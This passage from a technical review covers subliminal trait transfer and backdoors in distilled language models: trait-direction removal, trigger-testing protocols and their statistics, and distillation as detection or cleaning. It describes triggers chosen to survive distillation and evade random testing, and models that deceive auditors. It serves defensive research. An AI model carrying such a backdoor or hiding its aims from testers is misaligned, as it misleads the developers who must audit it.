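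For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 4, 1 and 4 along a perpendicular skill direction. The averages are 1 and 3, so the average change is mostly along the skill direction. The variances are about 0.0067 and 2, and the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the resulting estimate is almost entirely along the trait direction.

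Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true direction under three assumptions:

- The trait affects every dataset's change in the same direction, and much more evenly than any shared skill does.
- The strength of the trait in a dataset is unrelated to how much the dataset exercises any skill.
- What is peculiar to each dataset cancels out in the average.

The method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with rank-8 LoRA. Teacher models prompted to prefer certain animals produced data for ten tasks, including number lists, code, mathematical reasoning, lists of names or minerals, and news summaries. Seven of the tasks were new to subliminal learning research, and all of them could pass on preferences, though not for every animal. The news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but never passed on one for giraffes.

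For each task, they estimated the trait direction from the other nine and removed a share $\alpha$ of the student's change along it:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

They report that for every task they scored, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming performance. For the list tasks, they measured performance only by how often the output followed the required format, which is a weak check for lost skills. The mathematics questions and summaries were better checks.

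Very large values of $\alpha$ help identify an unknown trait. When $\alpha$ was between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. It named the animal as both its favourite and its least favourite, although the formula reverses the trait component once $\alpha$ exceeds 1, which might be expected to produce only an aversion. This suggests that the direction partly affects whether the model mentions the animal at all. At still larger values, the output became incoherent.

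The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires a test for the trait, although by then the developer should know what the trait is.

Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. They argue that it is mostly harmless if the method misses a trait whose transfer varies between datasets, because students will not inherit such a trait reliably. This argument is less convincing for conditional behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues' teacher inserted advertisements only in review summaries, so its effect would have varied greatly between datasets, yet the student reliably learned to do the same.

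| Defence | What the developer needs | Required knowledge of the trait | Tested on a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation (Tan and colleagues) | One dataset | A description, or a suspicion that it depends on an unusual token | Yes, in poisoned data |
| Consensus (Narang and colleagues) | Several independent sources | None | No |
| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | Many varied datasets from one teacher | None to find it | No |

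### Testing the student

After distillation, the developer has a student, its teacher and the training data. Sumit and colleagues recommend comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, trying several trigger positions, and training a reference student without the teacher. Together with the lessons from other experiments, this suggests the following test:

1. Collect candidate triggers from scanners, from rare strings in the distillation prompts, and from conditions a model already recognises, such as names, topics and languages.
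2. For each candidate, choose several harmless strings as controls before looking at any results. They should match the candidate in length and, ideally, in number of tokens.
3. Put the candidate and the controls into the same set of new instructions, at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. Include each instruction unchanged as well.
4. Give all the versions to the teacher, the student and two reference students, one trained on the same prompts without a teacher and one distilled from a clean teacher.
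5. Score the answers both by exact matching and with a judge model, and read a sample of them.

A student that reacts mainly to the candidate trigger and not to the controls has a backdoor. Comparing it with the two reference students then shows how much of the behaviour could have come from the data alone or from distillation itself.

Judge models make mistakes. One that wrongly flags 1% of normal answers will flag about three in 300, so a person has to read the flagged answers before concluding that the student misbehaved.

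Sumit and colleagues sampled eight answers to every test prompt, or 7,680 per model. Answers to the same instruction tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent answers would. The researchers therefore treated each instruction, rather than each answer, as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

### What 300 clean prompts can show

Suppose the student answers 300 clean prompts and none of the answers is bad. If the true rate of bad answers on such prompts is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

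$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, if the test prompts resemble those of real users. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

The test can't detect a trigger that isn't in the prompts, because a model with no backdoor and one that misbehaves only on a secret word would both be expected to give 300 good answers. Choosing prompts at random is unlikely to help. If one user prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, 300 random prompts have a 0.3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000. An attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger, such as one of the 90,000 five-digit numbers or one of the 10 billion ordered pairs from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

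### Using a student to detect the teacher's backdoor

The forum post *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, which describes the mango experiment, suggests that distillation could reveal backdoors. The students in that experiment talked about owls even without the trigger word "mango", so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have noticed the planted behaviour. Redwood Research's *Incriminating misaligned AI models* proposes a similar use of distillation for powerful models that can deceive auditors, in the hope that a weaker student would inherit the teacher's harmful aims but not its ability to hide them.

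This works for backdoors only if the student loses the condition but keeps the behaviour. The students in Dubiński and colleagues' French experiment kept the condition but answered in French much less often than their teachers, so they were harder to detect.

Mansurov and colleagues' refusal students give the idea a little more support. After logit distillation on Dolly, the students refused 3.72% of clean prompts on average, up from 0.94% before training. A tester would need about 460 clean prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. But the teachers refused clean prompts at similar rates, so testing the teachers directly would have worked about as well.

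A student that looks normal is also weak evidence that the teacher is clean, since the French backdoor almost disappeared from students' answers under more common LoRA settings. Checking a teacher through its student may be more useful for finding general aims, which affect a model all the time, than for finding rare triggers.

### Distillation as a cleaning method

Sumit and colleagues trace the idea of removing backdoors by distillation to Yoshida and Fujino (2020) and Li et al. (2021). The reasoning is that a clean student trained only on clean data has no opportunity to learn the trigger.

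For language models, distillation removes a backdoor most reliably when the student learns from text, as in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments. Two of the four students in those experiments were the same size as their teachers, so the removal did not depend on using a smaller model. Logit distillation is much less reliable, and De Muri and colleagues showed that an attacker can design triggers to survive it.

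Text distillation also doesn't remove behavior that appears in the teacher's answers, such as advertisements or the planted replies to triggered prompts. The student must start from a model without the backdoor, because training from the teacher's own weights is only fine-tuning the teacher, and backdoors often survive fine-tuning.

If the developer has to keep the teacher's weights, more targeted methods may do better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations while training it to behave well. The disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger, and the method improved backdoor removal in the tested models. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off certain internal features suppressed the change of language, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour.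 Disabling only the features that respond to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.
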